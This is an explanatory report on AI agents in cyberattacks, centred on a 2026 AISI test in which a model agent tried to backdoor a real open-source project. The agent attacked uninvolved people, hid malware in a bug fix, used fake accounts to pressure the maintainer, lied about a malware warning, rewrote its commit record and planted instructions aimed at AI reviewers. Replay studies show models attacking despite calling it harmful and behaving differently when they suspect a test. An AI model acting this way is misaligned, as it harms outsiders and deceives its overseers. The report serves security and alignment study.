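AI can now carry out long attacks, at least in tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

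Attackers have started using agents on real projects too. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) describes an "autonomous or semi-autonomous" account that attacked six major open-source projects in February 2026, using seven techniques in about 37 hours of activity. It ran its own code in several of them, including Trivy, the scanner that attackers used to reach LiteLLM the following month. It's unclear how much of the account's activity a person directed.

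### The attack on myNetwork

In July 2026 an AI agent tried something very like the XZ Utils attack without anyone asking it to. AISI was testing seven models on two simulated networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. The agents had open internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic sells only for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

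The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports the worst case, in which a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with its exercise and found a project whose name happened to match a word in the exercise's theme. That led the agent to a second developer. Neither developer had any connection with the test. The agent planned to put a backdoor in the second developer's software, wait for a machine in the simulated network to install the update, and take control of the machine. The plan couldn't have worked, because no machine in the exercise used the software.

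Over 34 hours, the agent tried to get its code into the myNetwork project. It hid malicious code alongside a genuine bug fix and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. SC Media reported that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old who saw the proposed change, warned the maintainer that it contained malware. The agent denied this, rewrote the record of its changes to hide the evidence, and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The maintainer rejected the code anyway. If it had been accepted, everyone who later downloaded the program could have installed the malware.

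AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, the last day of the attempt, and stopped all the tests within an hour. The team found no resulting harm, but it did find that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents had found and used accounts the first agent left behind.

The conditions made this more likely than in ordinary use. Customers don't normally get these models with the filters off. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and mistakes in some of the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. But in other runs the agents had everything they needed to solve the task properly, and some still went beyond it.

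Other tests have gone wrong in similar ways. Forkast reports that in one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI and 15 real systems downloaded it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems after a mistake connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. This suggests such behaviour is rare, though many of those records come from tasks in which a model had no opportunity to attack anyone.

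### Replaying the attack

The agent had written that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known this was false, by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. Agents on long tasks regularly summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

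With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

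The team thinks that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often invalid, and the clearly invalid ones always supported the conclusion that let it continue. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

In a wider test, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios similar to the original. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

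| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested, so they might act differently when they don't suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's rate may be misleading in the opposite direction, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may have thought that nobody could get hurt. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles that a more capable model might overcome, such as having no way to create an account.

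The incident weakens the sceptical argument from motive. Nobody involved wanted money, secrets or destruction, and the agent attacked strangers as a way to finish a task. It also worked much faster than Jia Tan, who spent years on a similar campaign of fake accounts and pressure. Thousands of such agents could approach thousands of maintainers at once, and an attacker would need only a few maintainers to agree.

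But the attempt failed for the usual reasons. A stranger read the code, the maintainer listened, and the agent looked more suspicious when it rushed to defend itself. It was also attacking a small project to win a game. The incident shows that a model can start a supply chain attack on its own, but it falls far short of showing that one could cause mass harm.

### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same abilities, because a model that can find a flaw can also report it or write a repair. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest between automated systems that search for flaws in open-source software. The systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Anthropic has since given Mythos models to selected organisations so they can find and repair flaws in widely used software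 before attackers get similar models.

AI could also review some of the code that nobody has time to read. Cesarano and Monperrus counted about 392 million lines of code behind one AI system. At roughly ten tokens a line and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read all of it once for about $4,000. A careful review would cost many times more, since the model would have to work out how the parts interact and people would have to check its warnings. Even so, a review that human teams could not do is becoming affordable. An AI reviewer that compared every new release of XZ Utils with its public source code might have noticed the hidden addition on the first day.

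There is already some evidence that this kind of checking works at scale. In Anthropic's search for past incidents, Claude reviewed 9.2 million records flagged by a first scan, far more than any human team could read. AI auditors have had some success with edited weights and poisoned training data, but much less with secret loyalties in finished models.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more will depend on the kind of weakness. For ordinary flaws in code, defenders have an advantage over time, because they can search a program for flaws before releasing it, and a single repair protects everyone who installs it. In the short run attackers may do better, because a hospital can take months to install a repair, while an AI agent can start using the flaw on the day it becomes public. Better code review does little against backdoors in a model's weights.

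AI reviewers are also a new target. During the attack on myNetwork, the agent hid instructions in its messages to try to get any AI coding assistant that read them to run its code. If thousands of projects relied on the same few models to check their code, an attacker who tampered with one of those models could get malicious changes past review in every project that used it.
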